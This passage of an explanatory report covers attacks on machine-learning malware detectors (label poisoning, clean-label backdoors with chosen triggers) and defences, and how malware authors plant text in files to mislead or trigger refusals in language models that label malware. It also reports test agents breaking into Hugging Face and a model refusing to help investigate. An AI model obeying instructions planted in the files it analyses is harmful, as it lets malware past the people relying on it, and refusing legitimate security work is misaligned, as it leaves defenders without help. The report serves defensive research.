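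This may explain much of the loss in the study, and the other results fit this explanation. Heavier alterations made up a larger share of the data, between 5.2% and 6.7%, but the threshold rose only to about 0.7 and the detection rate stayed at about 0.93. However, ROC AUC covers all possible thresholds and can hide a decline at the very low false positive rates that vendors need. Dolejš and colleagues don't report detection rates before and after poisoning at the same false positive rate, which would settle the question.

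If the threshold is the main problem, fixing it takes few labels. The vendor can set the threshold on a separate collection of clean files from trusted sources, such as software obtained directly from its developers. With 10,000 such files, a false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false alarms, give or take seven, which is precise enough to notice that the threshold is too high. The vendor would still have to keep the collection up to date.

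When the researchers gave the altered files their correct labels, the detector's performance remained stable, so better labelling would have stopped this attack. The evidence is preliminary because the experiment used a subset of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

### Backdoors with correct labels

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a malware detector even when the training labels are correct. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to harmless programs and submits them. Antivirus engines and analysts correctly label these programs benign, and the next detector trained on them learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless file. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

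In the earlier weighted-sum example, a malicious file scores 3.5 and the threshold is 1.0. The attacker picks a harmless feature that almost no program has and gets 1,000 benign programs with this feature into the training data. Every training file with the feature is benign, so training might give it a weight of −3.0. Adding the feature to the malware then lowers its score to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the detector misses it.

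If the 1,000 programs already look clearly benign, the detector can learn to classify them correctly without giving the trigger such a strong weight. The attack should work better with benign programs that resemble malware, because the detector then needs the trigger to classify them correctly. *RAMP* (2026) cites research that found this effect. It also notes that backdoors with correct labels are much harder to plant than those with false labels, but harder to notice.

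In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in malware detectors, as researchers had already done with image classifiers. They chose triggers by estimating how much each feature contributes to a detector's verdicts. On Windows files, the strongest attack used a trigger of eight features out of 2,351 and poisoned 6,000 of 600,000 training files, or 1%. A tree-based detector then recognised less than 3% of the malware with the trigger, though it had caught all of that malware before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1% on average.

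That attacker could set any feature to any value found in benign files. Severi and colleagues could reliably control only 17 features in real Windows programs. When the attacker was limited to these and had no access to the vendor's model, two detectors still caught 55% and 57% of the malware with the trigger. A weaker attacker, who also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous trigger, reduced detection by about 11% with 1% of the training set poisoned and 40% with 4%. In this dataset, 4% is 24,000 programs. Commercial training sets can contain hundreds of millions of files, so an attacker would have to submit millions to reach the same share.

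The attacker also has to choose between a strong trigger and an inconspicuous one. Rare feature values have more influence because few ordinary files contradict what the attacker wants the detector to learn, but they also make the poisoned files easier to find. Values that are common in benign programs hide the files better but have less influence, since more genuine files contain them. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies this choice separately from the choice of features, and measures how well the backdoor works and how easily data filters find it.

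Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, made backdoors harder to find by giving them a narrower purpose. A malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware, so their trigger works only on the author's own. After training, the detector should behave as follows:

- It calls the author's malware benign when the trigger is present.
- It still flags other malware that contains the trigger.
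- It still calls benign programs with the trigger benign.

This is possible because programs by the same author tend to share features, and the attacker computes a trigger that works only in combination with them. Such a backdoor changes less of the detector's behaviour, so a defender has less to find. One defence the researchers tested trains a second model to distinguish backdoored detectors from clean ones. It detected the backdoor of Severi and colleagues with an AUC of 0.919, where 0.5 would be guessing. On a dataset of about 150,000 Android apps, the new backdoor evaded this defence and three others. Building it into working apps made it slightly easier to detect, because the added code also introduced unintended features.

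In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested eight existing defences against backdoors and also got disappointing results. They then compressed the space of features that an attacker can exploit, which made detectors more robust and made some of the failed defences effective. A vendor may therefore do better by simplifying its features than by adding another filter.

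### Protecting the training data

The most convenient defence is to filter the data before training, because this needs no new labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested six defences, five of which removed the 5% of files in each class that looked most suspicious. The attacker had added only 3.711%, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison. But the attack still succeeded for 82.14% of the targets under the strongest defence. The filters screened for unusual files, and the attacker had deliberately kept the poisoned files' features close to those of ordinary files.

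The sixth defence trained five models on separate parts of the data and took a majority vote. Voting helps if the poison reaches only a minority of the models, but 100 altered versions of one target will almost certainly reach all five. A vendor would need more than 200 parts to be sure that most of them contained no poison. Each part would then contain fewer than 900 files, probably too few to train a good detector.

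Dolejš and colleagues' filter uses three models, trained on different groups of features, and accepts a file only if all three agree. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. One model stopped 94.2% by itself, so the other two added little. The researchers report no comparable figure for the lightly altered files, which did the most damage.

The filter kept only 84.5% of the clean data. At EMBER2024's rate of 50,500 files a week, a vendor would have to discard or check about 7,800 clean files. Checking them at one hour each would take nearly 200 analysts. Discarding them could also do harm, because a filter of this kind can throw away the same uncertain files that active learning would select. Lan and colleagues warn that removing suspicious files can reduce accuracy by more than would be acceptable in a working product.

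Limiting near-duplicates seems to be a better tradeoff. The attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* relied on many similar versions of each target, and was far less successful with five than with 100. The paper recommends that vendors identify groups of very similar files and limit how many files from each group they use in training, or how much weight those files get. This would also have reduced the influence of the ransomware variants that McAfee found. Vendors would lose some genuine data, since malware families and successive versions of legitimate programs also produce near-duplicates, but little of it would be useful. The attacker could make the versions less alike, but they would then probably lie further from the target and affect it less.

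Vendors can also check where files come from. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* advises them to record each file's source and keep public submissions separate from trusted collections. If a source later turns out to be bad, the vendor can remove its files and retrain. Vendors would lose much more by excluding public submissions altogether. Severi and colleagues explain that vendors rely on these submissions largely because benign software varies so much, including custom programs and many versions of popular ones. A detector trained only on well-known software would probably raise more false alarms on the rest. Source checks offer little protection against a patient attacker, who could publish a useful, harmless program that contains a trigger.

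Labelling files independently is the most direct defence against false verdicts. Sharov said that a company that analyses every file itself "will never be fooled like this", but acknowledged that Dr.Web can't collect all the clean files in the world and sometimes raises false alarms. Since a labelling budget won't cover every file, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends extra checks, such as a sandbox run or manual inspection, when engines disagree, when the number of flags is near the labelling threshold, or when a label changes abruptly. These rules would miss some of the attacks, because a newly altered file has no earlier label to change and a harmless program with 26 flags is well above the usual thresholds. Checking a random sample of files whose labels seem secure would help find such cases, but would spend part of the budget on files that are mostly labelled correctly.

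Finally, a vendor can wait before accepting a label. This should help most with mislabelled malware. It may help less against defamation, because when Miller and colleagues rescanned files, the files often gained detections but very rarely lost many. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* leaves the effect of later rescans to future work. Waiting also deprives the detector of the newest labels and does not stop a backdoor.

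## How AI systems label malware, and how malware misleads them

No vendor has enough analysts to label every file, but large language models can now do part of their work. Given a description of a file, a model can explain what the program appears to do and classify it as malicious or benign. A vendor can use that classification to block the file or as a label for training the next detector. In both cases, the malware's author controls some of the model's input.

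### What the model reads

A language model works on text, so other tools usually have to convert a compiled program into text first. The result may be a sandbox report or the output of a decompiler, which translates machine code into something like the original source code. A model can read scripts directly. If the malware is packed or stays inactive in the sandbox, the model gets little useful information.

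Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype agent announced in August 2025. An agent is a language model that can call tools and decide what to do next. Ire identifies the file's type and structure, and standard tools map the order in which parts of the program can run. The model then examines each function, summarises what it does and records the findings in a log. A validator checks the claims in the agent's report against the log, drawing on statements from Microsoft's experts. In one published example, the agent reported that a piece of code was a defence against debugging, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

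The validator can show that a claim lacks evidence, but Microsoft notes that only expert review can establish that the verdict is right. The log saves the reviewer time by pointing to the functions that matter.

### Rules written by a language model

*Trident* works from VirusTotal sandbox reports on 50,090 malicious and 40,803 benign files in the BODMAS dataset. Its researchers removed any fields that contained verdicts or static analysis results. They left out nearly half of the dataset's benign files because those files had no usable report.

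The researchers first asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to classify reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign files. It detected 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign files. At those rates, 100,000 files of which 0.5% are malicious would produce 481 correct alarms and about 8,750 false ones. The model called one properly signed program malicious partly because the program changed the computer's proxy settings. The researchers wrote a rule to flag this behaviour, and it matched 158 of 7,006 benign files.

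That check suggested a better way to use the model, which was to have it write detection rules from the reports of 4,307 malicious files, all from the first month of the data. The researchers kept 8,648 of the 13,998 rules, discarding any that didn't work properly or that matched a benign file in the validation set. They then grouped rules that described the same behaviour. A file that matches no rule counts as benign, one that matches rules from more than six groups counts as malicious, and anything in between is uncertain.

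Trident takes a majority vote among these rules, the language model and a decision-tree model that uses static features. It runs the language model only when the other two disagree. The table gives averages over the following 12 months.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | None |
| Rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | None |
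| Static tree model, trained once | 93.6% | 0.10% | None |
| Static tree model, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 1% of each month's files |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | None |

After a year, Trident's F1 score was still 97.5%, while the score of a tree model trained only once had fallen from 97.5% to 91%. New malware often behaves like older malware even when its static features are different. In October 2019, the static model missed 50% of the malware from families absent from its training data, while the rules with the language model missed 24%. The gap was much smaller in most later months, and in May 2020 the static model did slightly better. The malware that the rules missed mostly had very short sandbox reports, and the static model could still catch it.

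The monthly retraining that Trident replaces used about 66 new labels a month. At one hour per file, labeling would take less than half of one analyst's time, and at ten hours it would occupy about four analysts. Trident instead needs a sandbox run for every file. At the 526 seconds per run that Nguyen and colleagues measured, one month's files would take about 970 hours of machine time. Machine time probably costs much less than expert time, but the paper gives no cost per file. Each verdict would also take about nine minutes.

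The language model was trained years after BODMAS came out, so it may have seen information about these files. The researchers read several dozen of its answers and found no sign that it had memorised labels. A more serious limitation is that the people who wrote this malware in 2019 and 2020 weren't trying to evade Trident. The rules might stop working sooner against malware designed to evade it.

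### Easy files and hard files

Microsoft tested Ire on Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database and the benign ones from Windows Update. Ire detected 83% of the malicious drivers and flagged 2% of the benign ones, with a precision of 0.98.

A second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify and that were waiting for expert review. Precision was 0.89 and the false positive rate was 4%, but the detection rate was only 26%.

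These figures imply that about 55% of the hard files were malicious and that Ire flagged about 650 files in total. About half of the roughly 3,350 files it did not flag were malware, so a benign verdict from Ire was very little evidence that a file was safe. Ire could save experts time where the evidence of harm was clear. If analysts had accepted every malicious verdict without checking, they would have avoided about one review in six but let about 70 false alarms through.

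Language models have improved greatly since August 2025, so a current version might do much better, but the project's own page, Microsoft's *Project Ire*, repeats only the results for drivers. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that the agent had been right several times when it contradicted a human expert, but he gave no error rates for the agent or the expert.

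Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a case from 2026 in which an AI label could have saved time. On 28 May, one of 72 engines on VirusTotal flagged the file, too few to count it as malware under a rule that requires five flags. A week later, seven of 70 flagged it. Ire classified the file as malicious after a single run on the decompiled code. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, and Microsoft's researchers had chosen the file because its behaviour matched a published description of malware.

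### Text written for the AI analyst

The same file contained misleading function names that suggested it interfered with network traffic. Ire noted the names but didn't claim that the program did so. The file also contained the name of a known hacking group, and Microsoft warns that such text can bias a language model's verdict.

Some malware authors now add text to their files to mislead the AI models that label them. The model receives the security vendor's instructions together with the file's contents, so it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. In its simplest form, the author adds a statement that the file is harmless.

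Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected 84 samples from four malware families that contained text meant to mislead AI systems, dating from January 2025 to July 2026. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that the earliest was a short script with a comment that falsely described it as harmless. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread doesn't show that it works. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

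Other text is meant to stop the analysis altogether. AI services refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, so attackers can put text resembling such a request in a file. They did this in the Hades campaign of June 2026, which spread malware through public collections of software packages. SecurityWeek reports that a second wave on 8 June affected at least 29 packages. An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) found that the text could make badly designed systems refuse or reach a verdict too early. Conventional checks of the code and its behaviour still worked.

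ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group evidently thought an AI system might inspect the script, but the text doesn't show that the target had one. ESET also mentions a package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach the limit of how much text it can read before it got to the harmful code.

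The security company JFrog tested whether a refusal could be triggered, using one malicious file from the wider campaign that included Hades. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) reports that Claude refused in every setup JFrog tried. Gemini refused when a program called it directly but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the malware when a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal. Providers often adjust these filters, so results for particular products may already be out of date.

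These tests show that planted text can change or suppress an AI system's answer, but they don't show that the text has let malware through in a real attack. Planted text can even expose the malware. Koi, another security company, found a malicious package because its scanner flagged a sentence addressed to AI systems.

### When one model both labels and detects

A misled model does more damage if the vendor uses it for both detection and labelling. Suppose 1,000 new malicious files contain text that misleads the model 35% of the time, so 350 of them get benign labels. If the same model also handles detection, all 350 errors could go unnoticed. A separate static detector that ignores the text and recognises 90% of the malware would flag 315 of those 350 files, provided its errors are unrelated to the model's. Analysts could then review the flagged files, leaving 35 wrong labels unnoticed.

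Suppose the same model is also the detector and gives the same answer both times. It lets all 350 files through and then labels them benign. Nobody sees a disagreement, and the next detector learns from all 350 wrong labels.

Using two different models may protect the vendor only for a while. If the static detector trains on the language model's labels, it will gradually learn the same mistakes. Antivirus companies with no business ties may also rely on the same commercial language model, so a rule that requires flags from five unrelated engines could count the same model's verdict several times.

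### Checking the labels

Cohen and Fetterman both advise vendors to present a file's contents to the model as evidence and never as instructions. This should help against text that argues for a benign verdict, though ESET points out that current models can't reliably tell the two apart. It may not help against refusals, because a safety filter can react to the text wherever it appears and however the vendor has marked it.

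Vendors therefore also need a rule for what to do when a model refuses to analyze a file. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, agrees that a person should step in, but warns that the delay gives attackers time. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the platform's usual model refused to help investigate and staff had to switch to another (Bianco, 2026, *The safety penalty*). Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback. They would need to test the fallback on their own files, because more reasoning sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers when Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings.

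A vendor could instead treat every refusal as a sign of malware. In *Trident*'s trial, Google's filter blocked the answer for three of the 500 malicious reports and none of the 500 benign ones. But a trial of that size can't rule out a 0.6% refusal rate among benign files, which is 12 times the false positive rate Virus Bulletin allows. A refusal is therefore a better reason to review a file than to block it automatically.

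Recorded behaviour is harder to fake than the text in a file. A comment in a script doesn't change what the script does when it runs, and Trident's rules match particular actions regardless of the file's text. A vendor could refuse to accept a benign label from the model when the rules indicate malware. This check works less well if the malware stays inactive in the sandbox. Sandbox reports can also contain text that the program's author chose. In *Trident*'s tests, Gemini recognised one installer from its on-screen text.

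Vendors can also search for the planted text. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect it because it must be in plain text for a model to read it. Known sentences are easy to find, but malware authors can reword them, and legitimate programs that use language models also contain instructions for those models. Vendors should therefore send a matching file to an analyst unless they have other evidence that it is malicious.

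Finally, analysts can check a random sample of labels, including those on which all the systems agree. If a share r of the labels is wrong, the chance that n checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 1% of labels are wrong, checking 80 random labels has a 55% chance of finding an error, and checking 300 has a 95% chance. If 0.1% are wrong, checking 80 has an 8% chance. Sampling can reveal a widespread failure within days but may miss a small campaign for weeks. Analysts should reach their own verdict before they read the model's report, because a convincing but wrong explanation could mislead them too.

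## How detectors are made harder to evade

Even a vendor with perfect labels would learn about each evasive file only after it had appeared, so defenders also try to make detectors harder to evade. No known method makes evasion impossible, but a good one forces the attacker to do more than add a few harmless features to each new version of a file.

### Training on altered files

In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector while they train it and teach it the correct verdict on the altered files. A real attacker looks for the cheapest change that gets a file past the detector. The developer prepares for the most damaging change, and

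chooses θ to minimise the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all training files,

where the maximum is over every change δ in Δ(x), the set of changes permitted for a file with features x. The detector's parameters are θ, and the loss L is large when its answer is far from the correct label y. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled files.
2. Attack the current detector to find the permitted change to each file that raises the loss most.
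3. Adjust the parameters so that the detector gives the altered files their original labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack again, because the detector has changed.

In the earlier weighted-sum example, malware with a score of 3.5 fell below the threshold of 1.0 once the attacker added three harmless features with weights of −1.0. Training on copies of the malware with these features added might change each weight to −0.4. The attacker would then need to add seven such features. But benign programs with the same features would also score higher, so some might set off false alarms.

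If an altered copy of known malware still works, it is still malware, so it keeps the original's label and needs no new expert review. If the change breaks the program, a developer who trains on the copy is teaching the detector to flag a harmless file.

The protection covers only the changes that the developer permits and that the attack in step 2 can find. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four ways of altering malware, and according to *Mal2GCN* (2021), a paper on a related defence, training with each one made the detector robust against that one. Good results against familiar attacks can therefore be misleading. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz trained detectors on 1,033 altered files. About 95% of attacks then failed, and ordinary accuracy did not suffer, but the training examples and the test attacks apparently came from the same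 software package.

### Detectors that additions can't fool

Some detectors resist a whole class of changes without seeing examples of them. A monotonic detector is one whose score never falls when the value of a feature rises. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x. Suppose the detector flags a file with features x, and the attacker can only add features:

x ≤ x′, because additions never lower a feature.

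s(x′) ≥ s(x) ≥ t, because the score is monotonic, so the detector also flags the altered file.

The proof holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. A weighted sum is monotonic if none of its weights is negative. The malware in the example would then keep a score of at least 3.5 whatever the attacker added. But the detector can no longer count anything in a file as evidence that the file is harmless.

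Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this trade-off on the VirusTotal data of Miller and colleagues, using training labels that were available at the time. They first worked out in which direction an attacker can easily change each feature. Malware can open extra files or import extra functions, but removing an operation that it needs may break it. By contrast, anyone can strip a signature from a program, but few malware authors can get one from a trusted company, so the researchers defined the feature as the absence of that company's signature. They dropped features that attackers can easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which left about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

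The monotonic detector caught 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. When both detectors used stricter thresholds and a file was flagged if either one flagged it, the pair caught about 73% at a false positive rate of about 1%. At its stricter threshold, the monotonic detector caught 56%, so an attacker limited to the permitted changes could hide at most the other 17%.

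Microsoft adopted this arrangement in late 2018 and described it the following year. Its monotonic detectors caught less malware overall than the ordinary detectors running beside them. But one of them blocked malware that every other model missed on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft was describing its own product and gave no false positive rate, but this is still good evidence that the method is useful in practice. One of its examples was LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a valid digital signature. The monotonic models ignored the signature. Incer and colleagues gave some credit for signatures, but only those from companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malware in their data.

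### When adding something removes something else

The proof requires both a monotonic score and features that can't decrease when content is added to a file. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) found that the second condition can easily fail. They removed negative weights from MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and attacked it by appending data to 1,000 malicious files. Removing the weights cut the share of these files that evaded detection from 95.4% to 0.6%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4% and the detection rate from 97.2% to 88.8%.

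In theory, no file should have got through, but some did because of how MalConv handles padding. It pads short files to a fixed length, and it had learned to count padding as weak evidence of malware, probably because the malware in its training data tended to be smaller than the benign software. Appended data replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggested a simple fix, but *Mal2GCN* cites later studies in which appending still worked against this kind of network.

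The EMBER features have a similar weakness. Some record each character's share of a program's readable text, which attackers can lower by adding other text. Gimenez and colleagues compared several defences on these features and on 40 features they chose because attackers would find them hard to lower. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malicious files and counted a file as safe if every attack failed.

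| Features and defence | Model | ROC AUC | Files that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, no defence | Random forest | 0.962 | 81.0% |
| EMBER, monotonic score only | Decision trees | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| EMBER, features that attacks had lowered removed | Random forest | 0.952 | 100% |
| EMBER, ERDALT | Neural network | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| 40 chosen features, no other defence | Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% |
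| 40 chosen features, monotonic score | Decision trees | 0.762 | 100% |

A monotonic score gave no protection on the full EMBER feature set. With the 40 chosen features it stopped every attack, but the detector was much worse at distinguishing malware from benign software. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, distinguished them far better using the same features and was almost as hard to evade, though without a proof. Choosing the right features mattered more here than making the score monotonic. Each attack had only 60 seconds, so longer attacks might have succeeded more often.

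Gimenez and colleagues also proved that any detector that resists a given set of changes is equivalent to a transformation of the features followed by a monotonic detector. Their system ERDALT tries to learn the transformation from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent one, the first function's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotonic detector can safely use the sum. ERDALT offers no guarantee against replacements that were missing from its examples.

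Attackers can still evade detection by removing features. If the malware in the weighted-sum example lost both suspicious features, it would score zero. The attacker might rewrite the code to do the same job with other functions, or pack the program to hide those features from a static detector. He et al. report that recent attacks designed against particular defences have broken function-call features that researchers had considered robust. Many leading defences rely on those features.

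Dynamic features avoid some of these problems, since a packed program still has to act when it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from Kaspersky Lab, describes a detector that reads a log of a program's behaviour. New entries can raise the program's score but not lower it, so malware can't get back to a benign verdict by adding harmless actions, and the security product can stop it as soon as the score passes the threshold. The monotonic model lost some accuracy on complete logs.

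### Several models instead of one

A vendor can also train many models and check whether they agree. *When a Tree Falls* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2016) treats disagreement as a sign that the verdict is unreliable. A file that differs greatly from the training data forces each model to extrapolate, and models trained on different samples or features are likely to extrapolate differently.

Suppose a vendor runs 100 models on each file. It labels the file malicious if at least 75 models flag it, labels it benign if at most 25 do, and sends anything in between to an analyst. An attacker who lowers a file's count from 90 to 45 would evade a simple majority vote, but under this rule the file goes to an analyst. The attacker has to keep changing the file until at most 25 models flag it. The method needs no examples of attacks, but every uncertain file uses up part of the labelling budget. It also fails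 if the models share a weakness, because they will then give the same wrong answer.

Another approach is to vary which model classifies each file, so that the attacker has no fixed target to study. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) trains a pool of different models, some of them adversarially, and tests them against simulated attackers. For each new file, it picks one of the best models at random, usually favoring the stronger ones. Because only one model runs per file, StratDef is about as fast as a single detector, but it must keep several models in memory.

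In the hardest test on Android data, every file was malware altered by the strongest simulated attacker. StratDef recognised up to 52.6% of them, while an undefended neural network recognised 7% and another standard model 2%. But some single models with heavy adversarial training also passed 50%, so much of StratDef's advantage over undefended models may come from that training rather than from switching between models.

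Rashid and Such list several weaknesses in StratDef. It can't tell that an attack is in progress, and one way of setting the probabilities sometimes chose the same model every time, which turned the system back into a fixed target. In a follow-up, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023), they attacked several such systems, changing only lists of features. An attacker who saw only verdicts evaded the tested defences 69% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset, and usually needed fewer than 150 queries. StratDef was among the hardest to evade, with an evasion rate of about 20% on one Android dataset.

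On that dataset, however, altered files that were built with a substitute model and evaded StratDef at least once did so in 95 of 100 attempts on average. StratDef's models evidently shared many weaknesses, so choosing a different one seldom helped. On Windows data the average was 53 of 100 attempts, which would protect about half of the targets. A rule that flags a file if any model classifies it as malware was also hard to evade, but in the earlier study it raised the false positive rate on Android apps to as much as 25%.

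### Robustness when the malware keeps changing

A detector hardened on last year's malware may not be robust on this month's. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026) examines this problem using AdvDA, a detector designed to adapt to such drift with few new labels.

AdvDA turns each program into an image. One neural network reduces the image to 512 numbers, and a second classifies the file from them. A third, the discriminator, tries to tell from the same numbers whether the file is old or new. Apart from the discriminator, which has its own goal, training minimises

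loss on old files + 0.5 · loss on new files + 0.02 · Ω,

where Ω is large when the discriminator can tell the two groups apart. The first network therefore learns to describe old and new files in the same way, so that the many old labels remain useful for new malware.

The old malware dated from March to May 2024. In each month from July to November, the researchers added the labels of 500 random files, retrained the detector and tested it on the next month. They chose 500 because with fewer labels the detector became unusable at low false positive rates. Without an attack, AdvDA caught an average of 70.3% of malware at false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The benign files had no dates and came from Windows installations and common applications, so false positive rates in real use could be higher.

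The researchers then attacked AdvDA in two ways. The white-box attacker knew the whole model and used its gradient to slightly change the brightness of every pixel, without having to produce a working program. The black-box attacker saw only the model's scores and used a tool called MalGuise, which rearranges the flow of a real program without changing what it does. The white-box attack succeeded every time. MalGuise evaded AdvDA only 12.9% of the time, compared with more than 90% for MalConv. The researchers think this is because AdvDA's image network smooths over small local changes.

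The defence was to continue training AdvDA on altered files, either new ones only or both old and new. With small pixel changes, training on altered new files cut the white-box attack's success rate from 100% to 28.6%, and training on altered old files as well cut it to 3.2%. The table gives results for larger pixel changes and for MalGuise.

| Altered files used in training | White-box success, larger changes | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per monthly update |
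|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| New files, small pixel changes | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Old and new files, small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Old and new files, larger pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| New files, MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Old and new files, MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Robustness to pixel changes carried over from old files to new ones. This is useful because old labelled files are plentiful and altering them takes no new labels. With MalGuise, altering the old files as well brought little or no further gain. The difference between 5.1% and 3.2% is smaller than the variation between months, while detection of ordinary malware fell by almost 39 percentage points. The researchers explain that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so the altered old files resembled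 neither ordinary malware nor the new malware. The altered files also replaced the originals in training. Keeping both might have done less harm, but the study didn't test this.

Training against one attack did not reliably help against the other, and training on small pixel changes gave little protection against larger ones. A vendor therefore has to guess which attack to prepare for. MalGuise seems the better guess, since it produces working malware and needs no inside knowledge. Defending against it on new files alone reduced accuracy very little and added about half an hour of computing a month. The success rates apply only to malware that all nine tested versions had detected, which was as few as 54 files in one test, so small differences between the rates are weak evidence.

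The study suggests running two models, each trained against one of the attacks, and flagging a file if either classifies it as malware. An attacker would have to evade both models with the same file, but the system would also raise the false alarms of both.

### What each defence costs

A defence is worthwhile if it adds more to the attacker's cost for each new variant than the vendor spends maintaining it. The studies used different data and attacks, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

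| Defence | Attacker's work per variant | Loss of accuracy | Computation | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A larger or unfamiliar kind of change | From almost none to 39 points of detection | About 3 to 77 times the training time for AdvDA | None |
| Monotonic detector | Removing or hiding suspicious features | 13 points of detection alone, under 2 beside an ordinary detector | One more model | None |
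| Review when models disagree | More changes, until most models agree | Some verdicts withheld | Many models per file | One per uncertain file |
| Varying the model | A change that fools most of the models | Depends on the models | Several models to train and store, one run per file | None |

Running a monotonic detector alongside an ordinary one seems to offer the best trade-off. It stops the easiest attacks with few drawbacks, and Microsoft's experience suggests that it works in a commercial product. Adversarial training on new malware is a sensible addition if the vendor can produce altered files that still work. Varying the model adds less, because a file that evades one model often evades the others.

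None of these defences reduces the need for fresh labels. Incer and colleagues trained both of their detectors on files from before February 2014 and tested them again on files from June. The ordinary detector's detection rate fell from 69% to 45%, and the monotonic one's fell by about as much, from 57% to 33%. False positives fell as well, so part of the drop came from the detectors raising fewer alarms of every kind.

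The amount of work an attacker has to do may also be changing. Incer and colleagues reasoned that removing a feature takes more work than adding one because someone has to rewrite working code. AI agents like those in Anthropic's espionage case can do that rewriting if they have the source code, so it is unclear how much of the extra work remains for the attacker.
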